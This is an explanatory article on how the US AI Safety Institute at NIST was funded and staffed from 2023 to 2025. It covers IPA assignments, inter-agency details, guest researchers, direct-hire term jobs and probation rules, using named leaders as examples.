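# Temporary and borrowed staff at the US AI Safety Institute

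## How the institute began, and why it could not simply hire a permanent staff

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was a small federal office that tested advanced AI models and wrote voluntary guidance on their risks. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI's staff were a mix of temporary, borrowed and recently appointed people, largely because of how the government set up and funded the institute.

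### A new job for a standards agency

NIST's main work is measurement. It began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and took its present name in 1988. Its laboratories keep official US time, calibrate radiation instruments and publish encryption standards that protect card numbers online. It has no power to regulate, so its methods spread mostly because companies and other agencies choose to use them. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) traces NIST's interest in AI to work on information retrieval and speech recognition in the 1990s. In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI.

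Bloomberg Government put NIST's workforce in December 2024 at 3,400 employees and about 3,500 guest researchers, students and postdocs. A guest researcher works at NIST under an agreement but is not its employee. Roughly half the people at the agency were not regular staff, and NIST was already used to hosting people for short stays when AISI arrived.

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. It gave NIST several tasks, including writing guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Two days later, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the new institute in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), timed to an international summit on AI safety in the United Kingdom. NIST would lead the institute, which would develop standards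 for testing AI models and provide places to test them. From the start, Commerce said the institute would rely on outside expertise from universities, industry and civil society.

AISI's legal basis was the president's direction and the executive order. Congress had passed no law creating it, defining its duties or giving it posts. This let the administration move fast, but an executive order cannot appropriate money, and a later president can revoke it. In February 2024 Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, called the institute an "unfunded mandate" in comments to VentureBeat and contrasted it with the $100 million behind its British counterpart. By December 2024 Donald Trump, then president-elect, had promised to repeal the order, and industry groups were pressing Congress to fund AISI and make it permanent.

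Chowdhury saw the choice of NIST as host as a safeguard. She told VentureBeat that NIST's people are federal employees, not political appointees, so they do not serve at the whim of whoever holds power. That fairly describes NIST's established career staff, but the new institute still had to recruit its own, and how much of that protection each person had would depend on how they joined.

### The first leaders

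Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named the institute's first two leaders on February 7, 2024, three months after the announcement. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, Elizabeth Kelly, the director, came from the White House, where she was a special assistant to the president for economic policy and had helped write the executive order. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, was already at NIST, where she had led the work on the Risk Management Framework and had most recently been associate director for emerging technologies in the Information Technology Laboratory.

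In April Raimondo added five more people, whose backgrounds appear in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*:

- Paul Christiano, head of AI safety, had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group.
- Adam Russell, chief vision officer, directed the AI division of the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California.
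- Mara Quintero Campbell, acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, had been deputy chief operating officer of the Economic Development Administration, another Commerce agency.
- Rob Reich, senior adviser, was a professor of political science at Stanford, on public service leave.
- Mark Latonero, head of international engagement, had been deputy director of the National AI Initiative Office at the White House.

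Of the seven, only Tabassi came from NIST. Kelly, Campbell and Latonero came from elsewhere in the federal government, and Christiano, Russell and Reich from outside it. Commerce announced their titles and duties but not the legal form of each appointment, and apart from Reich's leave, the two releases contain few clues about it. Someone with a title such as "head of AI safety" could be in a permanent job, in a fixed-term job or on loan.

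### Ten million dollars from a smaller budget

In January 2024, senators from both parties (Todd Young, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Maria Cantwell) asked the Senate's appropriators for $10 million to set up the institute in fiscal 2024, which ran from October 2023 to September 2024. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) quotes their letter, which lists additional staff first among the ways they expected NIST to use the money, followed by testing environments and joint research partnerships.

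The spending bill that followed allowed up to $10 million. Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* presented this as a down payment on AI safety. The four senators welcomed it as initial funding in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

But *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), a set of slides by the acting head of NIST's Program Coordination Office, listed the $10 million as a reprogramming, meaning that NIST could move that much to AISI out of research money it already had. Funding for NIST's research programs fell from $890 million in fiscal 2023 to $857 million in fiscal 2024.

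The cut is easy to miss because the account that pays for the laboratories grew over the same year, from $953 million to $1,080 million. All of the growth was in community projects, which rose from $62.5 million to more than $222 million. Congress earmarks that money for outside recipients, and it only passes through NIST. If NIST moved the full $10 million to AISI, the rest of its research had about $43 million less than a year earlier.

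NIST did not move the full amount at once. Its director, Laurie Locascio, told the House Science Committee on May 22, 2024, that the agency was spending $6 million on the institute (FedScoop, *NIST would 'have to consider' workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through*, 2024). She added that without more money it would be "very, very tough" to keep up the work on guidelines, model evaluations and research.

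### What NIST asked for in fiscal 2025

The request for the following year was several times larger, but the figures differ between documents. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* sought an increase of $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, on top of a base of $35.0 million, for a total of $82.7 million. Locascio's prepared testimony for the May hearing, *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond* (2024), put the request at $50.0 million for the executive order and AISI together. In written answers to the committee after the hearing, NIST kept the $50 million figure but called it an increase of $41.7 million. Of the $50 million, $40.1 million was for AISI and $9.9 million for AI work in the laboratories.

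The figures differ mostly because they cover different things. The $82.7 million covers a broad AI portfolio across NIST, the $50 million appears to be the part tied to the order and the institute, and the $40.1 million is the institute's own share. The two increases still differ by $6.0 million, which NIST did not explain in its answer.

The $6 million gap may reflect a change in the starting point. NIST drew up the budget submission against a stopgap level of funding, before Congress had settled fiscal 2024, so the starting point probably included no money for AISI. By May NIST was spending $6 million on the institute. If the agency then counted that sum as part of its new starting point, the increase needed to reach $50 million would have dropped from $47.7 million to $41.7 million. This is an inference from the numbers, and the match could be a coincidence.

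The submission is also the best evidence of the staff that NIST wanted. In it, NIST asked for 44 new positions, which would have raised the number in this AI portfolio from 28 to 72. All 44 were full-time permanent posts, and NIST requested no temporary staff. The posts were for 14 computer scientists, 12 IT specialists, 10 social scientists, 4 program managers and 4 administrative and technical support staff, at salaries from about $75,000 to $164,000. Because new posts take time to fill, the agency counted on only 33 full-time equivalents in the first year. The positions were for the whole AI request, and NIST did not say how many would be in AISI.

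The plan put only about $5.7 million of the $47.7 million toward pay and benefits for new staff, compared with $27.5 million for research contracts and grants. The staff money comes to roughly $173,000 for each of 33 full-time equivalents. At that rate, the $6 million for 2024 would have paid for about 35 people if AISI had spent it on nothing else.

So on paper, AISI could afford a few dozen salaries. But permanent posts also need money from later budgets, and AISI had no law or settled funding of its own to guarantee it. For those years it depended on a budget request that Congress was free to ignore. A U.S. House of Representatives committee report on the fiscal 2025 spending bill set NIST's total $83.5 million below the administration's request, although it raised the research account. NIST expected to evaluate three benchmarks on new AI testbeds in 2025 and twelve in 2029 if it received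 the requested increase, and none in any year without it.

### Adding people during a hiring freeze

The fiscal 2024 cut had already affected hiring. Locascio told the House committee that NIST had had to "stop hiring and filling gaps", according to FedScoop, and named core standards work, electric vehicle standards and clinical and biological standards among the areas where growth had paused. Taylor (2024), in *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*, also reported that the agency froze hiring and reduced its numbers of students and postdocs. Asked about a further 6% cut proposed by House Republicans, Locascio said that NIST would have to consider reducing its workforce.

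Her prepared testimony does not mention the freeze, so its terms are known only from two press accounts of what she said aloud, neither of which gives a start date or a list of exemptions. The written answers help explain why a freeze was a likely response. NIST told the committee that Congress passed the fiscal 2024 budget so late in the year that the savings had to come from non-labor spending the agency had not yet committed, such as grants, contracts and travel. Grants and similar awards absorbed $12.3 million of the $33 million cut. NIST was protecting its existing staff at the expense of almost everything else, which left little room for new staff.

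AISI was the visible exception to the freeze Locascio described in May. Raimondo had announced its five additional leaders in April. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, released in May, mentioned that the institute had recently established a presence in the San Francisco area. When the committee asked why that strategy document had taken so long, NIST replied that AISI had needed the three months since Kelly's appointment partly to build its team. Taylor reported that the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, praised NIST's AI work but feared that new responsibilities would draw attention away from its core programs.

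Neither Locascio's reported remarks nor NIST's answers explain how AISI could add people while other parts of the agency could not. There were several possible ways. NIST could reassign its own employees, as it did when it widened Tabassi's role. It could also borrow people who did not need a vacant NIST post, such as federal employees on detail, who keep their permanent positions elsewhere, and professors on loan, who keep their university jobs. An agency that freezes its own hiring can usually make exceptions, and AISI could pay those hires with reprogrammed money. Direct-hire authority can speed up such hiring by letting an agency skip the usual rating, ranking and veterans' preference steps when candidates are scarce or the need is critical, but it does not fund salaries.

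Borrowing staff therefore suited AISI in 2024, when it needed specialists within months and could not count on the next year's budget. The freeze may not have forced every such choice. Some people may have wanted a short stay in government and a job to return to, and NIST had long worked with visitors.

How many people came by each route remains unknown. The published numbers describe NIST as a whole (3,400 employees and about 3,500 others), the 28 existing and 44 requested positions in its AI budget, and the seven leaders whom Raimondo named. None of them is a count of AISI's staff. A year after the executive order the U.S. Department of Commerce reported that it had "established, staffed and stood up" the institute, but no public breakdown of that staff by type of appointment is known. The status of any one person has to come from evidence about that person, and the main possibilities are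 these:

| Way in | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| IPA assignment | A university, a state or local government or another eligible organization lends someone to a federal agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and remains that person's employer. |
| Detail | A federal employee temporarily takes on other duties or works at another agency, while the permanent position stays where it was. |
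| Guest researcher | A person works at NIST under an agreement without becoming its employee. |
| Term appointment | A person takes a federal job whose end date is fixed at the start. |
| New permanent job on probation | A person takes a federal job with no end date, but at first the agency can dismiss them with few procedural protections. |

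## People borrowed from universities, other agencies and outside bodies

AISI could borrow people in several ways, depending largely on where they already worked. A professor could come on an assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). An employee of another federal agency could come on a detail. NIST could also take in a guest researcher from almost anywhere, including a company. Most borrowed people kept a job elsewhere, but their pay, duties and protections differed a good deal.

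Adam Russell, AISI's chief vision officer, came on an IPA assignment. Conrad Stosz, who became head of policy, almost certainly came on a detail. The type of appointment is unclear for Rob Reich, Mark Latonero and Mara Campbell.

### Assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

Congress passed the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) in 1970 mainly to strengthen state and local governments, partly by sending federal experts to work in them. Within about five years, agencies were using the law to bring outsiders into federal work, according to *Governing by Assignment*, a 2024 Stanford law study by Cui, Ho and colleagues. By 2022, people on IPA assignments filled nearly one in eight full-time equivalent positions at the National Science Foundation.

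The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) allows only certain employers to lend staff: state, local and tribal governments, accredited universities and colleges, federally funded research centers, associations of state or local governments and officials, and some nonprofits. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its main functions is providing services such as advice, research or education to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The person being lent must have held a career position with the lender for at least 90 days.

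An AI company fits none of these categories, so OpenAI or Anthropic could not have lent AISI an engineer under the Act. A university could not have lent a doctoral student who worked as a research assistant either, because the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, excludes such students in its guidance, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*.

The agency can bring the person in on a temporary federal appointment or "on detail". The second name is confusing, because federal employees who move temporarily between agencies are also on detail, under different rules. The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* sets out what each form means for someone from outside:

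- On an appointment, the person draws a federal salary and counts as an agency employee for almost everything except retirement, life insurance and, usually, health insurance.
- On an IPA detail, the person remains the home employer's employee and counts as a federal employee only under a list of laws on ethics, conduct and liability.

That part of the law covers only state and local government staff, but a neighboring provision in the U.S. Code's *Assignments to and from States* treats people from universities and other eligible organizations the same way.

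Agencies mostly use details for IPA assignments. Cui and colleagues cite a 2006 memo in which the Office of Government Ethics said it understood virtually all IPA assignments to federal agencies to be details. They also cite a 2022 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, in which the agencies under review used only details.

On an IPA detail, the two organizations negotiate who pays, and the federal agency can reimburse the home employer for all, some or none of the salary and benefits. OPM advises that the organization that benefits more should usually pay the larger share. If the person fills an established federal position and their home salary is below the minimum for it, the agency must make up the difference.

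The General Services Administration, which brings in academics to evaluate government programs, told Cui and colleagues that it reimbursed $175,000 a year for a senior academic and $125,000 for a junior one. The senior rate is close to the roughly $173,000 per full-time equivalent that NIST budgeted for its proposed permanent AI staff in 2025.

The larger advantage of an IPA detail was that it did not need a vacant federal job. In a 1974 decision that the same study cites, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, held that someone on such a detail did not count against the agency's staff ceiling. That would have been useful to AISI during NIST's hiring freeze. OPM encourages agencies to use IPA assignments for hard-to-fill posts, including those in information technology, but it considers using them to get around a personnel ceiling contrary to the spirit of the program. A manager who needed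 an AI specialist and had no vacancy could easily have wanted an IPA assignment for both reasons.

#### What an assignee can do

The statute does not list permitted duties. OPM allows an assignee to lead a project, assign work and set deadlines, but not to rate federal employees' performance, discipline them or reward them. Other agencies have set different limits. Cui and colleagues found that the Department of Housing and Urban Development barred people on IPA details from supervising federal employees, while the US Geological Survey allowed it.

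More broadly, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees spending and management across the agencies, reserves "inherently governmental" functions for federal employees. These functions include determining agency policy and directing federal employees. An outsider may give advice or recommend a course of action as long as a federal employee can overrule it. OMB wrote this guidance with contractors in mind, and Cui and colleagues consider it a real legal question whether IPA assignees count as government employees under it.

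The ethics rules are closer to those for ordinary federal staff. The criminal conflict-of-interest laws apply to both forms of assignment. An assignee may not take part in a matter in which the assignee, a close relative or the home employer has a financial interest. For instance, a professor on loan to AISI could not have helped decide whether the institute gave a grant to the professor's university. Assignees also may not disclose confidential information or represent outside parties in matters affecting the government, and they are subject to the federal limits on political activity.

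#### How an assignment ends

An assignment can last up to two years, and the parties can agree to extend it by up to two more. After four continuous years, the person must return to their home employer for at least 12 months before starting another assignment.

Either the agency or the home employer can end an assignment at any time. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, whichever ends it early should give 30 days' notice and a statement of reasons "where possible". The assignment also ends automatically if the person stops working for the home employer, so a professor who lost or resigned a university post would lose the federal role.

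OPM tells agencies to write agreements that give people on assignment the right to return to their old job or to one with comparable pay, duties and seniority. It also tells agencies not to offer them permanent appointments during the assignment, because the program is not meant to help anyone change careers.

An IPA assignee therefore has very little security in the federal post. New leaders at Commerce or NIST could have sent a borrowed professor home within weeks without dismissing anyone. Rumman Chowdhury saw NIST's career staff as protected from political change, but that protection did not extend to assignees. Assignees did often have a secure job to go back to, which newly hired federal employees usually did not.

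### Adam Russell and Rob Reich

The clearest evidence concerns Russell. His staff page at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, *Adam Russell*, says that he "served on IPA to the Department of Commerce" to help set up AISI. Commerce announced AISI's leadership on April 16, 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). The announcement called Russell the current director of the Information Sciences Institute's AI division, which is consistent with him keeping that job.

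The USC page does not specify whether Russell was on an IPA detail or a temporary appointment, or how USC and AISI split his salary. If his time at AISI was like most IPA assignments, he was on detail and stayed on USC's payroll.

His departure date is also unclear. An assignment that began in April 2024 could have run until April 2026 without an extension, so the two-year limit alone would not have forced him out before AISI became CAISI in June 2025. An Information Sciences Institute page describes him as AI division director before he joined "TIP", which is probably the National Science Foundation's technology directorate. He may have gone back to his USC job first, as people on IPA assignments are meant to, but the page does not date either move.

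Russell, who was on loan from a university, also shows how much responsibility a borrowed person could have. According to the same page, he was responsible for developing AISI's strategic vision, which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo released in May 2024. The arrangement is compatible with OMB's rule, because an outsider can draft a strategy that a federal official then adopts.

Reich's case looks similar but is less certain, because his public service leave shows that he kept his position at Stanford but not how NIST engaged him.

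Reich may have been on an IPA assignment, since Stanford is an eligible employer. He could also have taken leave and accepted an ordinary temporary federal appointment, which requires no agreement between the university and the agency. Under an IPA agreement, Stanford could have ended the assignment and might have kept paying him, but it would not have been a party to a separate federal appointment.

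The U.S. Department of Commerce assigned him to advise the institute and lead its contacts with civil society organizations. Someone could do this work under either arrangement, so his duties also don't show which one he had. The announcement gave no end date for his leave.

### Details between federal agencies

A detail is simpler because the person is already a federal employee, keeps the pay and benefits of their permanent position, and returns to it when the detail ends. The home agency normally keeps paying the salary, and the host agency may reimburse it.

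Details have no single time limit like the two-year rule for IPA assignments. The Department of Health and Human Services' policy, for example, refers to separate regulations for details in general, for employees in the excepted service (federal jobs outside the standard competitive hiring system) and for senior executives (HHS). The agencies generally agree on the length, and the employee usually has no right to stay with the host if either agency wants to end the detail.

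An employee detailed from another agency remains a federal employee, so federal ethics law still applies, the employee can carry out inherently governmental functions, and OPM's limits on supervision by IPA assignees do not apply. This was an advantage for a new office that needed people who could run things as well as advise.

#### Conrad Stosz

Conrad Stosz was director of AI at OMB, which he had joined as a policy adviser in July 2022. He helped shape Executive Order 14110, which gave NIST much of its AI work. CDO Magazine's *OMB’s Director of AI Conrad Stosz Joins NIST AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported that he started at AISI on a temporary assignment in April 2024 and later became its head of policy. He announced the change on August 15, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

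A detail is the most likely explanation, though neither outlet used the word. The IPA covers moves between the federal government and outside organizations, so it would not have applied to a federal employee moving from OMB to NIST. Stosz also wrote in his August announcement that he was "wrapping" two years at OMB, which suggests that he still belonged to OMB during his first four months at AISI.

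Stosz left OMB for a full-time job at AISI, but it is unclear whether that job was permanent. Both outlets wrote that he had moved permanently. In the LinkedIn post they quoted, Stosz wrote that the temporary assignment had become "a full-time gig". A full-time federal job can still have an end date, and a permanent one can begin with a probationary period.

The loan gave both sides about four months to try the arrangement before he changed employers. OPM's advice against offering permanent jobs to IPA assignees did not apply to him, since it concerns people from outside the federal government. OMB may have paid all or part of his salary during the loan, but from August it would presumably have come out of NIST's budget.

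#### Mara Campbell and Mark Latonero

Campbell, AISI's acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, came from inside the Commerce Department. She had managed internal operations for 300 staff at the headquarters and six regional offices of the department's Economic Development Administration.

The word "acting" means that she held the post provisionally, but it does not show whether she was on loan. An acting official may be on detail from another agency, or may have transferred permanently while the new agency decides how to fill the job. Commerce could have used either arrangement, because both agencies belong to it.

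Her background suited the post. The U.S. Department of Commerce made her responsible for coordinating staff and overseeing the institute's operations. That would have been awkward for an IPA assignee who, on OPM's reading, could not rate or discipline federal employees.

Latonero came from the National AI Initiative Office at the White House. Earlier, he had been a senior policy adviser at NIST and worked on its AI Risk Management Framework. He could have come to AISI on detail, returned to NIST as an employee or taken a new appointment.

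Latonero's White House title does not prove that he was a regular federal employee when he moved, because a senior official in a White House AI office could be on loan from a university. Cui and colleagues found that Lynne Parker, the National AI Director earlier in the Biden administration, was on an IPA agreement.

Commerce's announcement described Russell's outside job in the present tense and said Reich would be on leave from his, but it described Campbell's and Latonero's previous jobs in the past tense. The past tense is a weak clue that Campbell and Latonero had given up those jobs. It may equally reflect the usual style of press releases, which often give a person on detail the new title and mention the old one as background. The announcement covers only their arrival, so it does not help establish when Reich, Campbell or Latonero left.

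### Guest researchers at NIST

NIST could host outside researchers at AISI under arrangements it already had. Bloomberg Government counted about 3,500 guest researchers, students and postdocs at NIST, slightly more than its 3,400 employees. NIST (2024) gave lower figures in a filing to OMB about its records on visitors, with about 3,000 employees and 2,800 "associates and facility users". The two counts probably cover somewhat different groups, but both include about as many outsiders as employees.

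"Associate" is a much broader term than "guest researcher". It covers contractors as well as scientists, and NIST's filing mentions work ranging from laboratory research to construction and maintenance. The term can also include other kinds of borrowed staff. A U.S. Department of Commerce privacy notice lists employees of other government agencies among NIST's associates, and NIST's intake form allows an associate's sponsor to be an organization that has signed an IPA agreement (NIST). The number of associates therefore includes more than guest researchers, and an associate could have come by any of the routes in this section.

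A guest researcher in the narrower sense must be technically qualified, and either works with NIST staff on a project of mutual interest or does research on NIST's behalf (NIST). A US citizen proposes an idea to a laboratory division, which sends a short description to the laboratory's director for approval (NIST, *Guest Researchers*, 2009). Citizens of other countries apply through a separate program.

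NIST's standard *Domestic Associate Agreement* (2015), which is older than AISI, requires the researcher to give up any claim to government pay for the work. Federal employees and people working under a federal grant, contract or similar agreement are exceptions. Most guest researchers therefore need an employer, a fellowship or savings to live on. NIST can sometimes contribute, and in its 2024 filing it mentions subsistence payments to some foreign associates.

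The host division decides how long the researcher will stay. Extensions are typically for a year at a time, and access to NIST's computer systems stops when the agreement ends. A sentence in NIST's *Domestic Guest Researcher Agreement* (2010), an earlier version of the form, let the agency, the researcher or the researcher's employer end the arrangement at any time. The 2015 version omits that sentence but doesn't promise a minimum stay. Neither version gives the researcher a right to a job afterwards, so someone on leave from a university would depend on whatever the university had agreed to.

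Guest researchers must follow NIST's administrative, safety and security rules, and their form includes a warning that theft of trade secrets can bring up to ten years in prison. The form does not list the conflict-of-interest laws that apply to IPA assignees, and it gives guest researchers no authority to supervise employees or decide policy.

Under the form, a guest researcher may not work on projects that could involve another organization's trade secrets without an explicit exception from NIST. This would have been a particular problem for AISI, because one of its main jobs was to test advanced models before their developers released them, and a company would want to protect the details of an unreleased model. NIST also states that results from guest research are public, because the agreement does not provide for confidentiality.

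NIST's standard arrangement suited open research, such as work on how to measure a model's abilities, better than tests of a company's unreleased system. NIST could approve exceptions or use a different agreement. It also takes in "research associates" under cooperative research and development agreements with companies, universities and other organizations. Those agreements can keep results confidential.

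### Checking the associates

NIST screens associates before letting them in. According to its 2024 filing, an associate gives NIST a CV, identity details, information about the home employer and basic security information before arriving. A guest researcher's file then goes through several levels of management, and the security office can start a background investigation. People whom NIST exempts from the full process get no badge or access to its computer systems and have an escort at all times on campus.

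In December 2023 GAO recommended that NIST learn more about its domestic associates. The concern was research security, including the risk that an associate had undisclosed obligations to a foreign government. According to a summary by Frank Lucas, the chairman of the House Science Committee, NIST should collect and review information about these associates' other positions, current and pending research funding, and any participation in foreign talent recruitment programs. It should also require them to keep this information up to date. NIST already used a template to collect such information from foreign associates.

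In its written answers to the committee, NIST agreed with the recommendation, but it had not yet fully carried it out. It had worked out a review process and asked OMB for permission to use the foreign associates' template for Americans too. In the meantime, it was reviewing US associates who worked on its CHIPS semiconductor program, using information it could already collect. Reviews of all other US associates would have to wait for OMB's approval.

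NIST must have completed the answers at least ten months after GAO's report, because they refer to a funding notice of October 18, 2024. For most of AISI's first year, an American guest researcher there would have gone through the ordinary identity and security checks but probably not the fuller review of funding and foreign ties. This gap is notable because AISI was testing models for capabilities of national security concern, but it is not evidence that anyone there had foreign ties.

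GAO had also recommended that NIST evaluate its research security training for staff. NIST planned to attach a survey to an updated counterintelligence course, which it expected to introduce by the end of 2024, and to finish the survey by the end of 2025.

### What NIST's staff pages can show

NIST's online staff pages often put a status mark after a person's name. NIST's *Jodi Casabianca* (2026), for example, marks a research scientist at CAISI as "(Fed)", evidently meaning a federal employee. NIST's *AI Standards and Guidelines Group Staff*, which lists the staff of a different AI group at the agency, uses "Fed", "Assoc" and "Ctr", the last presumably for contractors. Of the nine people on that list, five were federal employees, two were associates, one was a contractor and one had no mark.

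The marks would be an easy way to sort AISI's staff if they were complete, but they are missing where they would help most. NIST's *Adam Russell* and NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly*, the page of AISI's first director, both have empty brackets after the name. Russell was on an IPA assignment and Kelly had come from a White House job, so empty brackets don't show how a person joined. They may be empty because the website fills in the mark from a current staff directory and leaves a blank once someone has gone.

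Even a complete set of marks would not show everyone's exact employment status. "Assoc" could mean a guest researcher, an IPA assignee on detail or an employee of another agency. "Fed" would not distinguish permanent employees from those on fixed terms, or new employees on probation from those with full job protection.

None of the AISI leaders and officials in this section is known to have been a guest researcher. Guest researchers were common at NIST, so AISI may well have had some in 2024. CAISI advertised for them in December 2025.

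### The consortium was not staff

A much larger group of outsiders worked with AISI without joining it. In February 2024 the institute launched a consortium to contribute to NIST's work under the executive order. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* described it as more than 200 stakeholders, including academic institutions, unions and nonprofits. Large technology companies such as Meta also belonged.

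The consortium's members were organizations, whose employees could contribute to its work while remaining entirely outside NIST. Membership alone did not give those employees a post at AISI or an AISI manager. They could become NIST associates, but that would have required a separate agreement. Counting the consortium as part of AISI's workforce would make an office of perhaps a few dozen people look several times its real size.

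Bloomberg Government named Stanford among the consortium's universities, and Stanford was also Reich's home employer. Commerce selected Reich for a post at AISI, and Stanford gave him leave to take it. The university's membership in the consortium did not make his Stanford colleagues AISI staff.

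## New employees, fixed terms and probation

AISI also hired its own employees. Unlike the professors and officials it borrowed, they were on NIST's payroll and usually had no other job to return to. Between October 2024 and January 2025, the institute advertised for technical specialists to test AI models, supervisors to manage that work, and policy analysts. Its job notices are the best public evidence of the terms it offered, but they don't show how many people it hired, because NIST could fill several positions from a single notice.

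### Direct hire

AISI used direct-hire authority for all three kinds of job, so it could skip the usual ranking and choose any applicant who met the minimum qualifications.

NIST had two possible sources for this authority. One was its own personnel system, which began in the late 1980s as an experiment ordered by Congress. Under the plan that NIST published in the Federal Register (1997), it could recruit directly for all mid-level and senior scientific and engineering jobs, but it still had to rank the candidates if more than three qualified. In August 2012, NIST permanently adopted the version of direct hire in general civil service law, which doesn't require ranking (NIST 2012).

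The other, newer source dated from December 2023, two months after Biden's executive order, when OPM authorized every agency to use direct hire for AI work in several occupations, including IT specialist, computer scientist and program analyst. MeriTalk reported that the permission would run until the end of 2028 unless OPM withdrew it earlier.

AISI's notices cite a "severe shortage of candidates" but not the legal source. The IT jobs could have come under either OPM's permission or NIST's own shortage categories. The policy analyst job fits OPM's permission better, because it was administrative and NIST's categories were mostly scientific and technical.

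Direct hire removed some steps but not all. NIST kept each notice open for about a week, then had to check qualifications and give priority to well-qualified federal employees who had lost their jobs elsewhere. Technical hires also had to pass a drug test and file a confidential financial disclosure. The Institute for Law & AI found that other expedited routes, such as IPA assignments and appointments of outside experts, routinely take three to six months. If direct hire took as long, people who applied for the technical job in November 2024 would have started in late February 2025 at the earliest.

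### What AISI offered

NIST sorts jobs into four career paths, each with five broad pay bands, instead of using the General Schedule, the grade system that covers most federal office workers. AISI's technical staff belonged to the scientific and engineering path (ZP), which includes computing. Its policy analysts belonged to the administrative path (ZA).

The broad bands let managers offer a scarce specialist a higher starting salary. Under the 1997 plan they could add a recruitment allowance of up to $10,000 or 25% of basic pay, whichever was greater. But no salary could exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior officials. That ceiling was $191,900 in 2024 and $195,200 in 2025, and the salary ranges for AISI's technical jobs reached it.

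The details below come from NIST's *Management and Program Analyst (AI) Job in Washington, DC* (2024), *IT Specialist (AI) Job in Anywhere in the U.S. (remote job)* (2024) and *Supervisory IT Specialist (AI) Job* (2025).

| Job | Open for applications | Salary range | Listed as | Conditions in the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy analyst | October 30 to November 6, 2024 | $99,200 to $153,354 | Permanent | Possible probationary period |
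| IT specialist | November 13 to 20, 2024 | $103,490 to $191,900 | Permanent | Possible trial period; extension up to four years |
| Supervisory IT specialist | January 16 to 22, 2025 | $120,579 to $195,200 | Temporary | Possible trial period; extension up to four years |

The IT specialist listing describes the job as permanent but includes a sentence about extensions, and a permanent job has no end date to extend. The job was probably for a fixed term. The sentence also appears in NIST's version on USAJOBS, the government's jobs site, so the site that copied the listing did not introduce it. NIST used the same sentence for the supervisor, whose job it listed as temporary, but not for the policy analyst.

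If that reading is right, AISI was not offering its model testers the kind of permanent post that NIST had requested in its fiscal 2025 budget. NIST did not give a reason for using fixed terms, but they would have made sense for an office without secure funding.

### Temporary, fixed-term and probationary jobs

It is easy to call all of these people temporary, but the word covers quite different situations.

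A temporary appointment is for short-lived work and, under the general federal rules, normally lasts a year or less. A term appointment also has an end date, but it is for longer work, usually more than one year and up to four. When the date arrives, the job ends without the agency having to dismiss anyone. The supervisor's job was listed as "temporary", but it could last four years, so it looks like a term appointment.

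AISI's policy analysts had permanent jobs, with no end date, but NIST could dismiss them fairly easily while they were on probation.

An employee can be on a fixed term and on probation at the same time. A model tester on a four-year appointment could lose the job within months if probation went badly, and the appointment would still end after four years if they passed.

### How long probation lasts

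Most permanent federal jobs are in the competitive service, where probation lasts one year. In the excepted service, the equivalent trial period is two years, or one year for veterans with hiring preference.

AISI's direct hires were in the competitive service, since OPM's *Direct Hire Authority* rules out its use for excepted jobs. The technical notices mention a "trial period". Federal rules use that phrase for excepted jobs and for the first year of a term appointment in the competitive service, so it is another sign that these jobs had fixed terms.

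NIST's research staff can be on probation for much longer. NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)* (2012) confirmed a probationary period of up to three years for employees in the ZP path, on the grounds that research results are often hard to judge after one. Under the 1997 plan, a supervisor could end probation at any time after the first year. So a permanent computer scientist at AISI could have been on probation until 2027, while a policy analyst hired on the same day would have finished in 2025.

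NIST had to restate the rule because of two decisions by the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, in 1999 and 2002. The court read civil service law as protecting employees who had either finished probation or completed a certain amount of continuous service. A NIST scientist in the second year of probation could therefore already have full appeal rights, which defeated the purpose of a longer probation. In 2012 NIST waived the continuous-service route for ZP staff, using the power Congress had given it to depart from some personnel laws.

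The three-year probation may not have applied to fixed-term employees. NIST set a one-year trial period in a later notice for a similar technical job at CAISI, and AISI's term employees in 2024 probably had the same.

### Dismissal and appeal during probation

Once employees have finished probation, an agency that wants to remove them must usually give them 30 days' written notice and a chance to respond. They can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears disputes between federal employees and their agencies.

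New employees had far less protection in early 2025. The agency had to tell them in writing why it was dismissing them, but the dismissal could take effect the same day. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order on "Strengthening Probationary Periods in the Federal Service"*, the reason had to concern performance or conduct. Agencies could also dismiss someone over a problem that predated the appointment, such as a false statement on an application.

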